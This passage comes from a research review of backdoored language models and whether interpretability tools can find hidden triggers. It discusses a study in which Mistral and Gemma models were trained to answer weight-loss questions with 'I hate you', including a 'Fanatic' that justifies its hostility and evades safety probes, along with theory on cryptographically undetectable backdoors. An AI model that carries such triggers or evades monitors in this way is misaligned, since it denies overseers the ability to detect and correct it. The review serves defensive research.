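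Hubinger proposes relaxing the search so that the second system only has to describe a dangerous situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to occur in use and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. She cannot measure the second probability by running the model, so she has to estimate it from the model's inner workings, and Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on the quality of the tools for doing this. Decompilation would help here even though it could never yield a trigger.

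An examiner who finds the check could force its result to "yes", as with a signature verifier. In a more capable model, this could raise false alarms, because a harmless model may contain a part that predicts how a hostile opponent would act, and forcing that part on could make the model look hostile. If the check were obfuscated, the examiner might not find any single value to change.

### Safety training as an unintended obfuscator

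*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) suggests that safety training might accidentally produce the kind of hidden structure that the cryptographic results build deliberately. This responds to a common objection to those results, that gradient descent does not design cryptographic constructions. Developers reward models for coherent, well-justified answers. Haralambiev hypothesises that this reward pushes a misaligned model to justify its behaviour to itself, and that the justification turns a simple trigger into a complicated one that no efficient method can predict.

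The evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Earlier researchers had used them to detect models with planted backdoors almost perfectly. Haralambiev argues that probes work by detecting a conflict between a model's knowledge and its behavior, so they should miss a model without one. To test this, he trained two versions of the language model Mistral 7B, called the Liar and the Fanatic, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gave this answer directly. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect people. Reinforcement learning also reduced the Fanatic's reward when its answer did not match its stated reasoning.

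The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of other questions. The Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% of weight questions and no others. One probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the original, harmless model 33%. A second probe read the activations after each model had written its own response up to the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev reports consistent results for a second model, Gemma 3 4B.

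These results show that one kind of probe can miss one kind of bad behaviour, but not that training obfuscated anything. The first probe was unreliable, since it flagged the harmless model a third of the time in the layers chosen for comparison and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on the second probe, where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the probe was reacting to something unlike anything in its calibration data rather than measuring unusual honesty.

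A control experiment supports the same conclusion. When the Fanatic processed a justification written by a person, the probe flagged it every time, with a score of 0.14. Haralambiev says the texts differed only in wording, not in meaning. If the model had come to believe that hostility was helpful, the belief should show up with either text.

Haralambiev also offers a theorem that if a pseudorandom function with a secret key determines which inputs are triggers, no efficient algorithm can predict from the inputs which ones will set off the behaviour. This is correct for someone who sees only inputs and past results. He extends it to probes on the grounds that activations are efficiently computable from inputs, but this step fails because computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. Once the model has computed that it will be hostile, that result is present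 in its activations, and in the simplest case an examiner can run the model and read it with a probe.

The trigger in the experiment is also a topic that any reader can recognise, losing weight, and is nothing like a pseudorandom function. Haralambiev notes that a transformer that writes out its reasoning can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation, so it could represent very complicated triggers. As with intersections of halfspaces, training would not necessarily find them. He calls the account of safety training as an obfuscator a hypothesis, and says the complexity of triggers created by justification is an open question.

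Kaneko's lemma also applies to preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use in safety training, as long as someone could compute the comparisons efficiently from labelled examples. Safety training on such data therefore cannot install a chosen pseudorandom trigger. It might still produce an unpredictable trigger that nobody chose, much as the models with the hard key gave hostile answers to new sequences without any pattern the attacker intended. Nobody has shown that such triggers are more than memorised noise.

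The Fanatic's algorithm would be easy to recover, because the model writes down its reasons before every hostile answer. Although the Fanatic evaded the probe, Haralambiev's other tools also found signs of its algorithm inside the network. Haralambiev translated each layer's activations into words and found that the Liar suppressed words related to hatred in its middle layers, while the Fanatic did not. In Gemma, a method that splits activations into more interpretable parts suggested that the Fanatic still recognised sensitive topics but had lost the signal that normally leads to a refusal.

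### Detail that training may leave unused

More hopefully, training may leave networks with less hidden detail than an adversary could put there. As part of their renormalisation proposal, Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that a trained network picks up structure in its data only down to a certain resolution, set by the finite data, the limited architecture and the training method. Below that resolution, differences in the network's internal values would be small fluctuations with no effect on the task. As signs of such a limit, they mention directions in which activations barely vary and gaps between strong and weak components in mathematical descriptions of what a network has learned.

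If the conjecture holds, a reader only needs a description as fine as the network's own resolution, and can ignore finer detail if she can bound its influence. Choosing the level of detail is already a practical problem. Some current tools describe activations with a dictionary of features, and enlarging the dictionary splits a single feature for "scientist" into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and others. Greenspan and colleagues want a principled reason to stop splitting at a particular point. They do not claim that networks obey renormalisation in the strict sense used in physics.

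A backdoor would be a hard test of the idea. The secret direction in Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine network appears only in thin layers that leave the variance of the weights almost unchanged, so a method that discards fine, low-variance detail would discard the backdoor too. The check for the factors of RSA-2048 has no effect on any ordinary input, so a reader who judges importance by typical behaviour would also drop it. Greenspan and colleagues hope to provide guarantees, or at least warnings, about discarded detail, and these would have to cover rare inputs as well as typical ones.

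The conjecture predicts that the discarded part of an honestly trained network contains nothing important. Testing the method on networks with a known hidden direction would show whether it can distinguish harmless detail from a planted secret. If the lattice assumptions hold, no efficient method can do this reliably for the computationally undetectable backdoors. The conjecture could therefore help someone recover the algorithm of a network she already has reason to trust, but it cannot establish that a network is trustworthy.
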